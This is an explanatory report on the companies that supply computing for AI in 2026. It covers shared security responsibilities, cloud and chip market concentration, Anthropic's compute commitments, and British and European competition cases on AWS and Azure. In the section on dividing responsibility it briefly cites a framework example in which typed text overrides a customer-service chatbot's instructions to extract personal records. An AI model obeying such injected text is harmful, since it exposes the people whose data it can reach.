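# Market concentration and security duties among providers of computing for AI

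## How AI runs on rented computers, and who protects what

Cloud computing is the renting of computers over a network. The customer pays for the processing, storage and connections it uses, and another company owns the machines and buildings. Most AI systems run on rented computers, both during training and in public use. They need accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic of AI, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Google's TPUs, and few organisations can buy, house and power enough of these for a large model. Two sorts of company rent them out. The hyperscalers, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, run cloud data centres on the largest scale and sell nearly every kind of computing. Neoclouds such as CoreWeave and Nebius are newer and mainly rent out AI chips.

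An AI developer that rents computers puts its most valuable property and its users' conversations on another company's machines. If that company has an outage or lets an intruder in, it matters how many other customers depended on it, who was responsible for security, and what a contract or law could have required it to do. These questions are hard to answer without knowing which company runs which layer.

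### One request and the companies it passes through

When an employee types a question into the business version of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, the laptop encrypts the text and an internet company carries it to a content delivery network. This is a company that uses machines in many cities to respond to users from nearby, filter out hostile traffic and pass the rest on. ChatGPT uses Cloudflare. According to OpenAI's July 2026 list of the outside companies that process its business customers' data, Cloudflare does this work in the data centre closest to the user.

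Cloudflare passes the question to OpenAI's software, which checks the user's account, adds the instructions and earlier messages that the model needs, and sends all of this to a model as the prompt. The software runs on other companies' machines. The list names six suppliers of cloud infrastructure: Microsoft, CoreWeave, Oracle, Google, Amazon and the chip maker Cerebras. Microsoft's entry covers 23 countries, while Amazon's covers only the United States. Customers cannot tell from the list which of the six handled a particular question.

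The prompt finally reaches a server full of accelerators in a data centre. The model weights, which are the trained model's learned numbers, are already in the accelerators' memory, loaded from a copy on nearby storage. The accelerators run the prompt through the weights and produce the answer a fragment at a time, and the answer returns by the route the prompt took. The prompt and answer need to stay in memory only for the seconds this takes. Whatever OpenAI keeps for longer, such as the chat history, goes onto storage systems. Snowflake, which provides a data warehouse in the United States, is also on the list.

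The employer owns the laptop, a telecoms company owns the line, Cloudflare owns the first server, OpenAI owns the software and the weights, and a cloud company owns the machines that run them. The cloud company often also owns the long-distance cables. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, says its backbone has nearly 20 million kilometres of fibre.

Counting the six infrastructure suppliers on one company's list can overstate how independent they are, because one supplier may rely on another. In October 2025 Cloudflare listed CoreWeave and Nebius as suppliers of its own AI service, and Google and Oracle as suppliers for parts of its platform for software developers. A fault at CoreWeave wouldn't necessarily stop Cloudflare from delivering ChatGPT, since Cloudflare's AI service is a separate product.

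### What a customer can rent

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator, describes two basic kinds of cloud service in its *Cloud services market investigation* (2025). With infrastructure as a service (IaaS), customers rent raw processing, storage and networking and run their own software on them. Platform services come with more of the software in place for building, testing and running applications. The CMA found that only a small number of customers, mainly AI model developers, were renting accelerators as raw infrastructure.

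Most other businesses use AI as a hosted model. The cloud company runs the model, and the customer sends prompts to a web address and gets answers back without dealing with the machines. Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI work like this. The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), classifies them as platform services and places ChatGPT in the next category, finished applications.

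Raw infrastructure comes in two forms, virtual machines and bare machines. With a virtual machine, software called a hypervisor divides one physical server among several tenants, the customers who share the provider's machines, and each gets what looks like its own computer. With a bare machine, the tenant gets the whole server and no hypervisor, so something else must keep tenants apart. CoreWeave does this by moving networking and security work from each server's main chips to separate processors in the same server.

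### Regions, zones and the control plane

Providers group their buildings so that one fire or power cut doesn't shut down everything. AWS's *Regions and Availability Zones* defines a region as a cluster of data centres in one area, and an availability zone as one or more of those data centres with its own power, cooling and physical security. Every AWS region has at least three zones, many kilometres apart but all within 100 km of each other, so that a customer can keep identical copies of its data in several of them. A customer that runs everything in one zone doesn't get this protection. In October 2026 AWS had 124 zones in 39 regions. Other companies don't always build this way. AWS, which has a commercial interest in the comparison, says rivals often call a single data centre a "region".

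The control plane is the software a provider uses to assign machines to customers and to create, connect, authorise and remove those machines. AWS's *Control planes and data planes* describes what happens when a customer requests a virtual machine. The control plane finds a physical server with room, allocates network connections, prepares a storage volume, issues credentials and adds the firewall rules. The data plane is everything that then does the actual work, including the running virtual machine.

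An AWS engineer, van der Merwe (2026), in *On building scalable control planes*, compares the control plane to a thermostat. It repeatedly compares what exists with what the records in a database specify, and corrects any difference. At AWS's main computing service, one request for a machine triggers hundreds or thousands of internal calls before the customer receives it. This complexity makes the control plane the part more likely to fail, which AWS's *Static stability* assumes from the start. AWS engineers therefore try to keep machines that are already running working when the control plane fails.

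The employee's question to the chatbot doesn't ordinarily go through the control plane, which set up the server earlier. If the control plane fails, a well-built chatbot keeps answering, but its developer can't add servers as traffic rises or replace ones that fail. Van der Merwe calls this kind of outage bad, but one where everything stops catastrophically worse. Van der Merwe also warns that each new feature or dependency could accidentally break the guarantee that running servers survive a control plane failure. AWS also gave each zone its own control plane for this service, with its own database, so that a database failure would disable the control plane in only one zone, not the whole region.

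### Who secures what

Providers split security work with their customers and call the published split "shared responsibility". AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model* makes the company responsible for security "of" the cloud and the customer responsible for security "in" the cloud. For a virtual machine, AWS secures everything from the host operating system and hypervisor down to the physical building. The customer patches the guest operating system (the one inside the virtual machine), manages its own applications and configures the firewall that AWS supplies. For more fully managed services, such as the file store S3, AWS also runs the operating system, and the customer remains responsible for its data, encryption options and permissions.

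Customers who rent a bare server take on more of the security work. Under Oracle's *Security Overview*, a customer on a bare server with no Oracle software is responsible for the operating system and everything above it, including configuration and patching. Oracle remains responsible for the building and the hardware. It also wipes and reinstalls the firmware, the low-level code inside the hardware, before each new tenancy, because one tenant could otherwise leave a back door there for the next.

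CoreWeave also provides bare machines but maintains more of the software on them, so the term "bare machine" doesn't by itself establish who patches what. CoreWeave maintains the operating system image and the accelerator drivers, and the customer chooses among the published versions. For servers already in use, the customer must also queue the reboot that applies an update. A flawed version can therefore keep running after CoreWeave has published a fix.

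Microsoft names four things that stay with the customer under every arrangement: data, endpoints (the laptops and phones), accounts and access management. Put together, the providers' pages give roughly this division:

| | Bare machine | Virtual machine | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Firmware | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Operating system | Oracle: tenant. CoreWeave: provider maintains it, tenant picks the version | Provider for the host, tenant for the guest | Provider |
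| Access keys | Tenant | Tenant | Tenant |
| Weights | Tenant | Tenant | Provider, for the copy it runs |
| Prompts | Tenant | Tenant | Tenant for what it sends, provider for copies it keeps |

The customer is always responsible for guarding its access keys, the passwords and digital tokens it uses to command the control plane. A thief who has them may be able to start, copy or delete machines remotely. The provider supplies the sign-in system. Oracle, for example, holds the customer responsible for all activity under the customer's account.

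Responsibility for protecting model weights depends on the service. Microsoft leaves customers who rent infrastructure to secure their own models. For hosted models, it includes the weights among the things to be safeguarded at the platform layer, which is generally the duty of whoever runs that layer. According to AWS's *Data protection*, AWS keeps a separate account for each model developer in every region where Bedrock operates, copies the developer's software into it, and gives the developer no access. The developer therefore can't read customers' prompts, and presumably can't check for itself how well AWS guards the weights there.

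A company's choice of model affects whether AWS keeps its prompts and who may read them. According to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS stores nothing for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. For Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, AWS keeps prompts and answers for up to 30 days and its staff may review them, because Anthropic makes human review a condition of access. Anthropic doesn't receive them. For these models, a customer whose settings forbid retention gets an error instead of an answer, unless it qualifies for an exemption. If Bedrock sends the request to another region for processing, the stored copy stays in that region.

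CoSAI also divides responsibility for the parts of a prompt. The customer is responsible for what its users type, whichever type of service it rents. It is also responsible for the standing instructions to the model when it rents raw infrastructure or a platform, but in a finished product the application's developer is. The model's developer is always responsible for the safety instructions built into the model. In one CoSAI example, an attacker types text that overrides a customer-service chatbot's instructions and extracts personal records from a connected database. The model's developer is responsible for the model's vulnerability to such attacks, and the cloud company for isolating tenants from one another to limit the damage. The application's developer should have blocked the chatbot's access to the records, and the business that deployed the chatbot should have classified the data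 and decided what it could reach.

CoSAI's principle is that each component should have exactly one accountable party, but for platforms, its own table marks the documents that the software fetches to help the model answer as "shared". The framework leaves the consequences of a failure to contracts and the law. The providers' pages also warrant caution because they are the sellers' own accounts of where their duties stop. What the law adds to those duties differs between the EU, Britain and the United States. CoSAI noted that, as of May 2026, AWS had not published a division of duties specific to AI.

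### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers group what they protect under confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can read something. A chatbot that reveals personal records violates it. Integrity means that nobody has altered something without permission. An intruder who replaces a model's weights with a version that gives bad advice on one chosen subject violates integrity, even if nothing leaks and the service stays available. For this reason, CoSAI wants whoever serves a model to verify it when it loads and while it runs.

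Availability means that the system works when people need it. A single broken server can end a long training run. CoreWeave detects faulty hardware, stops placing new work on it and handles the repair, but the customer is responsible for saving progress regularly and not tying a long job to one server. A developer that doesn't take these precautions can lose weeks of computing even if its provider handles the fault correctly.

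Protecting one of these can weaken another. For example, storing a second copy of a model's weights in another region keeps a chatbot running if the first region fails, but it also gives thieves another place to try to steal the weights.

### Why weights are unlike other data

A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, take up little storage relative to their value. One trillion weights stored at one byte each fill about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Producing them can occupy thousands of accelerators for months, on top of the researchers' work and the cost of collecting the training data. A thief who copies the file gets the trained model without doing or paying for any of this.

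A thief can also use the file of weights as it is, given suitable hardware and some fairly standard software. Stolen customer records, by contrast, require a buyer or a victim to blackmail, and stolen source code requires engineers who understand it. One server with eight recent accelerators has enough memory to hold the trillion-number model, and the thief can rent one by the hour from the same market that serves developers.

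Encrypting the stored file only partly protects the weights, because accelerators ordinarily process them in readable form. Confidential computing tries to close that gap with hardware that keeps data encrypted or isolated even during use. A developer cannot cancel a leaked copy of the weights the way a bank can void a stolen card number, so the copy keeps working for anyone with the machines to run it.

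## Who owns the chips and who sells the cloud in 2026

A few companies own most of the machines that hold these weights, but how few depends on whether one measures customers' spending on cloud services or estimates how many AI chips each company owns. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rank near the top by both measures, but the two measures differ on the rest of the ranking and on whether the leaders are pulling ahead.

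### Shares of spending

Businesses spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, 55% more than a year earlier. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) breaks this spending down by provider, using estimates from the market research firm Synergy Research Group. Amazon had 26%, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%. Oracle and the Chinese company Alibaba had 4% each. SpaceX, which had bought the AI developer xAI earlier in the year, entered the top ten for the first time with 3%, as did Anthropic with 2%. CoreWeave and the business software company Salesforce also had 2% each, and twelve other companies, including OpenAI, had about 1% each.

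Amazon's share was down from 29% a year earlier because the market grew faster than Amazon's cloud sales, which rose 39%. Google's share rose three percentage points over the same period.

Press reports show the three leaders' combined share falling from 67% in the second quarter to 61% in the third, but most of that drop is an error. CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* gave the 67% as a share of all cloud infrastructure spending, but the individual shares in the same article (28%, 20% and 15%) add up to 63%. The 67% comes from Synergy Research Group's *Q2 Cloud Market Passes $143 Billion; Highest Growth Rate in Eight Years* (2026), where it covers only public cloud, meaning services that many customers share. The whole market also includes hosted private cloud, which a provider runs for a single customer, and the three leaders are weaker there. Synergy defined the whole market the same way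 in July 2026 as in November 2025, and the fall from 67% to 61% can be explained without a change of definition.

On a like-for-like basis, the three leaders' combined share fell from 63% to 61%, which is still an unusual move for this market. According to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025), their combined share took two years to climb from 61% to 63%, then stayed there until the middle of 2026. The true fall might be smaller or larger than two points because each company's share is rounded. For the third quarter of 2025, the rounded shares add up to 62%, but Synergy gave the total as 63%.

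Estimates of market share vary by research firm. Omdia's *Global Cloud Infrastructure Spending Hits $102.6 Billion* gave Amazon 32% of the market in the third quarter of 2025, while Synergy gave it 29% of a $106.9 billion market. That three-point gap is as large as the share Amazon lost over the following year.

### Shares of the chips

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, counts hardware instead. It converts each company's chips into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100 accelerators, based on how many simple arithmetic operations each kind of chip can perform per second at its peak. On this measure, Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. "Hyperscaler" here covers all five, two more companies than usual. The estimate stops at the end of 2025 because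 the data for early 2026 were incomplete when Epoch did the analysis.

Google owned much more AI computing power than any of the other four companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimated that Google had the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world's total. Almost 4 million of that came from its own TPUs. The other four got most of their computing power from Nvidia chips.

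These figures are less precise than "71%" implies. Epoch pieces them together from earnings statements, analysts' estimates and press reports, and converting all chips to H100 equivalents ignores differences in memory and software. In its newsletter, Epoch AI put the same five companies' share at "about two-thirds", up from about 60%. Both versions show a rise, which is probably the safer conclusion. The figures also go out of date quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom, the chip company that supplies Google's TPUs, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone, half of Google's stock of TPUs nine months earlier.

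### Why the two measures disagree

Meta is one of the four largest owners of AI chips but has no cloud business, so it doesn't appear in the cloud spending figures. Google rents out some of its chips but also uses them for its own models, for search and for choosing advertisements. This helps explain why it owns a quarter of the world's AI computing power but receives only 16% of cloud spending. Much of what businesses spend on the cloud also goes to databases, storage and websites that don't need accelerators. The Chinese companies on Synergy's list account for about 10% of spending, yet Epoch AI estimates that all Chinese customers owned just over 5% of AI computing power, excluding smuggled chips.

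Epoch AI attributes a rented chip to the cloud company that provides it, not to the developer using it. But Microsoft also rents computing from neoclouds and rents it to its own customers, who pay Microsoft even though a neocloud may own the server and have to repair it.

For a company that wants to know how many others will go down with it in an outage, spending is the better guide, because it covers ordinary websites and databases as well as AI. Chip ownership is more useful for asking who could train a large model, or whose buildings hold the weights of one. Neither measure shows who actually uses the chips, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) tries to fill that gap for five developers:

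| Developer | Computing used, December 2025 (millions of H100s) | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25 to 2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01 to 2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84 to 1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61 to 1.64 |
| SpaceX's AI division | 0.62 | 0.55 to 0.70 |

If Google's 5 million was a quarter of the world's total, the total was about 20 million, and these five developers used around 30% of it. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15% and owned almost none.

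### What it means to call Anthropic a cloud provider

Synergy Research Group's *Neocloud Market Forecast to Approach $400B by 2031* (2026) includes Anthropic and OpenAI in its list of cloud providers, in a separate category for platform companies that offer "cloud-like access" to models, even though Anthropic rents nearly all its hardware from other companies on the list. Including them makes sense because a business can send prompts to Claude through Amazon's Bedrock or directly through Anthropic and get much the same service. Counting only the Bedrock sale as cloud spending would be arbitrary.

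The 2% is a misleading guide to who has the machines, though. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* states that the two developers' cloud partners own "virtually all" of the computing capacity the developers use. A business that leaves Amazon's cloud and buys directly from Anthropic may still have its prompts processed in an Amazon data centre.

The arrangement probably also counts some money twice. According to a passage from SpaceX's share prospectus quoted in Willison (2026), a programmer's blog, Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing. That is $3.75 billion a quarter, or 2.2% of the $168 billion market. SpaceX's whole share is 3%, so if Synergy includes these payments, most of that share comes from one customer. Anthropic's revenue from selling models that run on the same machines then counts toward its own 2%. So the two newcomers, which make the top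 ten look more varied, may owe much of their place there to this one contract.

### Measuring concentration

Economists and competition authorities often summarise a market's shares with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. One takes each company's percentage share, squares it, and adds up the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding up the squares of companies' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and ten companies of equal size score 1,000. Squaring gives large companies much more weight, so one company with a 20% share adds 400 points, while twenty companies with 1% each add 20 in total. US merger guidelines call a market highly concentrated above 1,800.

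For the third quarter of 2026, the shares that Haranas reported give:

| Company | Share (%) | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 26 | 676 |
| Microsoft | 19 | 361 |
| Google | 16 | 256 |
| Oracle, Alibaba | 4 each | 32 |
| SpaceX | 3 | 9 |
| Anthropic, CoreWeave, Salesforce | 2 each | 12 |
| Twelve others | about 1 each | 12 |
| Everyone else | about 10 in total | at most 10 |
| Total | 100 | about 1,370 |

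This is about as concentrated as a market with seven equal companies, and comfortably below the American threshold.

Combining Anthropic and OpenAI with their suppliers, which one could justify because they run on those suppliers' machines, would still leave the index below 1,800. Combining two companies with shares a and b raises the index by 2ab, because (a + b)² is a² + b² + 2ab. Adding Anthropic's 2% to Amazon's share would raise the index by 104 points, and adding OpenAI's 1% to Microsoft's would raise it by another 38, bringing it to about 1,510.

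Changing the boundary of the market affects the concentration score far more. In public cloud alone, the three leaders had 67% in the second quarter. Without counting any other provider, they would contribute at least about 1,500 points, the total if they had equal shares. For infrastructure as a service in Britain, the CMA found that Amazon and Microsoft had 30 to 40% each. Those two alone would contribute 1,800 points if each had 30%, and 3,200 if each had 40%.

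Amazon and Microsoft appear in each of these calculations, but the market boundary differs. The world figure is low partly because it includes China Telecom, which a hospital in Leeds is unlikely to consider, and Salesforce, which is no substitute for renting a bare server. A sensible boundary includes only the companies that a particular customer could move to if its provider failed or raised its prices. For an AI developer that needs tens of thousands of accelerators in one place, that must exclude most of the companies with a 1% share. A worldwide score of 1,370 is therefore weak evidence that any given customer has much choice. The choice of boundary also matters a great deal in the British and European competition proceedings on Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds.

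### Who rents from whom, and who invests

The index also assumes that the companies in a market are independent. Cloud providers and AI developers aren't, because the developers rent computing from the providers and the providers buy shares in the developers. Anthropic's ties to its cloud providers became much clearer in October 2026, when it published its S-1, the document a company must file in the United States before selling shares to the public.

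*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic owes its three main cloud suppliers at least $276.2 billion, whether or not it uses the capacity. Anthropic pays only as the capacity is delivered, so a supplier that builds its data centres late is paid late. *Anthropic IPO Preview*, from an investors' website, lists the investments that some of these suppliers have promised to make in Anthropic.

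| Supplier | What Anthropic has agreed to pay | What the supplier has agreed to invest |
|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | Already a shareholder |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | $5 billion in April 2026, and up to $20 billion more if Anthropic meets milestones |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | Up to $5 billion |
| SpaceX | $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 | |

Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, found that Anthropic's computing suppliers are also among its lenders. Nvidia, whose chips many of these suppliers rent out, promised Anthropic up to $10 billion at the same time as Microsoft made its own promise.

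Critics often call such deals circular because part of the invested money returns to the investor as rent. The amounts in the table support a milder version of this complaint. Amazon's full $25 billion would cover less than a quarter of what Anthropic owes Amazon, and Microsoft's $5 billion would cover about a ninth of what it owes Microsoft. Anthropic has to find most of the rent elsewhere, and it now has substantial revenue to draw on. Zinner reports that computing and infrastructure cost Anthropic about twice its revenue in the first half of 2025, but 55% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, when revenue reached $16.3 billion.

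The effect of the shareholdings on Anthropic's security as a tenant is harder to judge. A provider that owns part of a tenant loses money if the tenant fails, which should make it reluctant to cut the tenant off. But Google and Amazon also develop their own models, and a tenant that owes each of them more than $100 billion can't credibly threaten to leave. The minimum payments probably matter more than the shares.

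Under the SpaceX contract, by contrast, either side can leave on 90 days' notice. Anthropic's firm commitment at any moment is therefore about $4 billion, though its payments would total about $44 billion if the contract ran to May 2029. SpaceX develops models that compete with Claude, and if it wanted the machines for itself, Anthropic would have three months to move its work elsewhere.

Anthropic's total obligations are much larger than its minimum payments to the three clouds. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reported on the S-1 as it stood in October. A November amendment listed $900.9 billion in purchases and leases running to 2045, mostly for computing (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026). Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. Josh You of Epoch AI, in *Anthropic’s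 compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, put the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter, an annual rate of about $40 billion. Anthropic expects demand to keep growing fast, but it must pay much of the $900.9 billion even if demand doesn't.

OpenAI rents computing mainly from Microsoft, which is also a large shareholder, and from Oracle and CoreWeave. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. The electrical capacity of the machines OpenAI uses rose from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI forecasts internally that it will pass 10 gigawatts in 2027.

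xAI took the opposite route. Before SpaceX bought it, it was the only major independent developer that owned most of the computing it used. SpaceX now rents some of that capacity to Anthropic and Google. Google is thus a landlord to Anthropic and a tenant of SpaceX, while Meta, which owns more chips than almost anyone, rents more from Google and CoreWeave. These companies compete with one another and still can't get enough machines without one another's help.

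### Are neoclouds and private data centres loosening the market?

Synergy Research Group estimates that neoclouds took in more than $25 billion in 2025, and that their fourth-quarter revenue was more than three times what it had been a year earlier. By mid-2026, nine of them were among the 40 largest cloud providers. CoreWeave joined the top ten at the end of 2025, having had almost no cloud revenue two years earlier, according to Synergy's *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion*.

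Forecasts of neocloud revenue in 2030 differ nearly fivefold. Synergy expects it to grow 58% a year and approach $400 billion by 2031, which implies about $250 billion in 2030. Gartner (2026), another research firm, expects neoclouds to take 20% of a $267 billion AI cloud market in 2030, or about $53 billion. Synergy's figure for neoclouds alone is nearly as large as Gartner's for the entire market, so part of the difference must lie in what each firm counts. Synergy Research Group's *Neoclouds Currently Growing by Over 200% per Year*, for example, counted OpenAI as the largest neocloud. The forecasts support little more than the claim that neoclouds will keep growing.

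The large companies have kept expanding too. Klein (2026), in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*, calculated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and SpaceX were investing at a rate of $1 trillion a year in the third quarter of 2026, three times the rate at the start of 2025. Epoch's five companies also increased their share of the world's chips during 2024 and 2025, when neoclouds were already booming. John Dinsdale, Synergy's chief analyst, told Haranas that many of the newcomers will struggle to make a profit and that some will merge or disappear. A customer that chooses a neocloud over a hyperscaler may therefore depend on a company that is less likely to survive.

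Developers' own data centres could change more. In its S-1, as quoted by Klein, Anthropic gives reducing its dependence on cloud providers as one reason for developing them. It plans to lease the buildings and hire specialist operators to run them, while buying some of the equipment itself. This would remove the hyperscaler's control plane, and with it one company that could fail or let an intruder in. Anthropic would also take on security duties that Amazon or Google now carries, including securing firmware and deciding who may enter the building, and would have to enforce some of them through contracts with landlords and operators. Its minimum payments to the three clouds come to less than a third of its $900.9 billion in obligations, which suggests that a large part of its future capacity lies outside those contracts.

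Neoclouds do not add a new maker of chips. They specialise in GPUs, and Nvidia is the dominant supplier of those, whereas Google and Amazon design their own accelerators. A developer that moves from Google's TPUs to a neocloud therefore gets a new cloud provider but loses an alternative to Nvidia. If Nvidia ran short of chips, or if someone found a serious flaw in the software that controls them, spreading work over four neoclouds would give little protection. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several supposedly separate systems at once.

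The argument that everyone depends on Nvidia is weaker than it was a year ago. Google has begun selling complete TPU systems to customers, and Haranas (2026) reported in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* that these sales contributed meaningfully to its cloud growth in the third quarter of 2026. The TPUs that Broadcom shipped that quarter have about a tenth as much computing power as all the AI chips in the world had at the end of 2025. Epoch AI (2026) plans to reconsider crediting every TPU to Google, because Broadcom intends to sell TPUs to customers such as Anthropic. These sales would give Anthropic a real second source of chips, but Google designs those chips and is already Anthropic's largest cloud supplier, a shareholder and a competitor.

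On balance, the evidence points to more companies renting out machines and perhaps two important sources of chips where there was nearly one. Dylan Patel, who founded the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, expects concentration to shift to the companies that rent the computing. According to Wallstreetcn's *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*, Patel forecasts that Anthropic and OpenAI will control most of the world's usable AI computing power by 2028. He reasons that the two will be taking half of all new capacity by the end of 2027, and that new chips do three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation, so half of the new capacity would outperform everything built before it. The forecast is far above the roughly 15% that they used at the end of 2025, and it depends on the industry adding 50 gigawatts in 2027 and 70 in 2028. "Control" here includes machines that the two companies rent.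 If Patel is even roughly right, several providers will depend on two customers for much of their income, as SpaceX's cloud business already seems to depend on one.

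## British and European competition proceedings on Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds

Few customers that are unhappy with their cloud provider move to another, and regulators in Britain and the EU have each investigated why. Both concluded that Amazon's AWS and Microsoft's Azure make leaving too hard, but they chose different remedies. Britain's CMA accepted promises from the two companies in March 2026. In December, the European Commission, the EU's executive, brought both clouds under the Digital Markets Act, a law written for the largest online platforms.

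Both cases bear on security, though it is not the main issue in either. A customer that can't credibly threaten to leave its provider has little leverage to demand better protection, and one that can't run its software on a second cloud has no fallback during an outage.

### The CMA's case in July 2025

British customers spent £10.5 billion on cloud services in 2024, and their spending had grown by nearly 30% a year since 2020. The CMA found that Amazon and Microsoft each received 30 to 40% of spending on raw infrastructure, while Google, in third place, received 5 to 10%. Spending on platform services was less concentrated, with 20 to 30% going to Microsoft and 10 to 20% to Amazon. Many smaller software companies also sell platform services, but they need infrastructure to run their products, so the CMA thought they put little competitive pressure on the companies that sell it.

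The CMA also looked at profits, because Amazon's and Microsoft's high shares could simply mean that they have the best products. For several years both companies had earned returns well above their cost of capital, which is the return investors require. In a competitive market, profits like that should attract newcomers who charge less. The CMA gave three reasons why this hadn't happened. A newcomer must spend heavily on data centres and networks and can't recover most of that money if it fails. Larger providers have lower average costs. Customers also prefer a provider with a wide range of services, which takes years to build.

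Existing rivals could still put competitive pressure on the two leaders by winning over their customers, but fewer than 1% of customers switch provider each year. Large customers often use more than one cloud, though they usually keep most of their spending with one. The low switching rate is limited evidence of weak competition, because satisfied customers also stay, and customers told the CMA that they valued the providers' quality and innovation. The argument that competition is weak therefore depends on whether something stops customers who would otherwise leave.

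The CMA identified two kinds of obstacle. One is the egress fee, the charge for moving data out of a provider's cloud. It most affects smaller customers and those that store a lot of data relative to their other spending. It also discourages rivals from competing for these customers, since a rival's offer has to be good enough to make up for the fee.

The other obstacle is technical. Each provider designs its own services and interfaces, the commands through which a customer's software uses those services. A program written for one of Amazon's databases may use commands that Microsoft's databases don't support, so someone has to rewrite those parts before the program can move. Someone also has to rewrite the rules that specify which employees and programs may read which files. Staff who have spent years on one cloud must learn another, and providers often don't explain well enough how to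 work around the differences. Customers who want to run one application across two clouds also face delays as data travels between them.

To illustrate what weak competition might cost, the CMA calculated that if prices were 5% above the competitive level, British customers would be overpaying by about £500 million a year. It didn't estimate how far above the competitive level prices actually were.

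### Microsoft's software licences

Microsoft also sells software that many businesses can't easily do without, including the server version of Windows, the database SQL Server and the Office programs. Customers can run some of this software on Amazon's or Google's cloud, but Amazon or Google must then buy a licence from Microsoft. The CMA found that the price Microsoft charges them can be higher than what some of its own cloud customers pay for the same product. In such cases, Amazon would have to charge more than Microsoft does just to cover the licence.

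Microsoft doesn't license some products to other clouds, and customers usually can't use licences they already own on Amazon's or Google's cloud either. The CMA found that businesses used some of these products disproportionately on Azure, and attributed this at least partly to the licensing terms. Its estimates of Amazon's and Google's profit margins on services that include Microsoft software were consistent with "partial foreclosure", in which the terms weaken the two as competitors without shutting them out. The CMA acknowledged that margins alone aren't conclusive evidence of foreclosure.

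This part of the case is only about Microsoft. Amazon, which has the larger cloud business worldwide, is one of the injured parties here.

### What the CMA did not find harmful

Cloud companies often give new customers credits for free computing. Small providers can't match the credits that Amazon, Microsoft and Google give. The CMA accepted that this could hurt small providers but didn't find that it was harming competition yet. It left open the possibility that credits could do so if they grew or covered more.

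It also cleared committed-spend agreements, in which a customer promises to spend a minimum amount, usually in return for a discount. These agreements influence where customers run their software, but the CMA found that rival providers could compete against them profitably. That reasoning is most convincing before a customer signs. Once an AI developer has promised one provider tens of billions of dollars, as Anthropic has since done, a rival's lower price is of little use for the capacity already under contract.

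The CMA concluded that AI had "yet to materially alter" how cloud companies compete. Accelerators are no substitute for ordinary servers, so competition in renting out one did little to restrain prices for the other. Amazon, Microsoft and Google were earning more from selling access to AI models, but this was still a small part of their business, and few customers chose a cloud for its AI. The CMA expected AI to matter more later but didn't predict which of the three would gain.

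The group that ran the investigation recommended that the CMA investigate whether to give both companies "strategic market status", a British legal label that allows the CMA to write binding rules for a particular company. The group called this "the only effective remedy capable of comprehensively addressing" the problems it had found. The CMA's board was to decide whether to follow the recommendation.

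### Promises instead of a cloud investigation

The board did not follow it. On 31 March 2026, in the CMA's *Actions on Cloud and Business Software* (2026), it announced that it would rely on voluntary steps by Amazon and Microsoft and review them after six months. It also announced an investigation into strategic market status for Microsoft's business software, to start in May. The two companies published their promises to British customers on the same day:

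| | Amazon | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Free data transfer for customers who switch | For 180 days, up from 90 | For 180 days, up from 60 |
| Data transfer for customers who use two clouds at once | At cost, as a contractual right | At cost, as a contractual right, including over its premium network |
| Direct links to other clouds | To Google at once and Microsoft by summer 2026, with a free tier, starting in London | To Amazon by summer 2026 and Google by early 2027 |
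| Requests for compatibility from rivals | Existing channels | A new process within six months |
| EU technical standards for compatibility | Will work with the CMA to extend them to Britain | Will apply in Britain those it adopts under EU law |

Free transfer now begins when a customer decides to move even one service, so a business can move its database elsewhere and leave the rest. The direct links save customers from building the network connection between two clouds themselves. Amazon also promised better documentation and more work on a single control panel for several clouds.

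The board's main defence was that the software investigation, together with continued talks about the cloud, was the fastest way to make a difference. If the talks fail, it can still open formal cloud investigations. The board also chose software because it had seen no material progress on the licensing problem since July 2025. Giving Microsoft's software strategic market status would allow the CMA to set binding rules on those licences without designating Azure.

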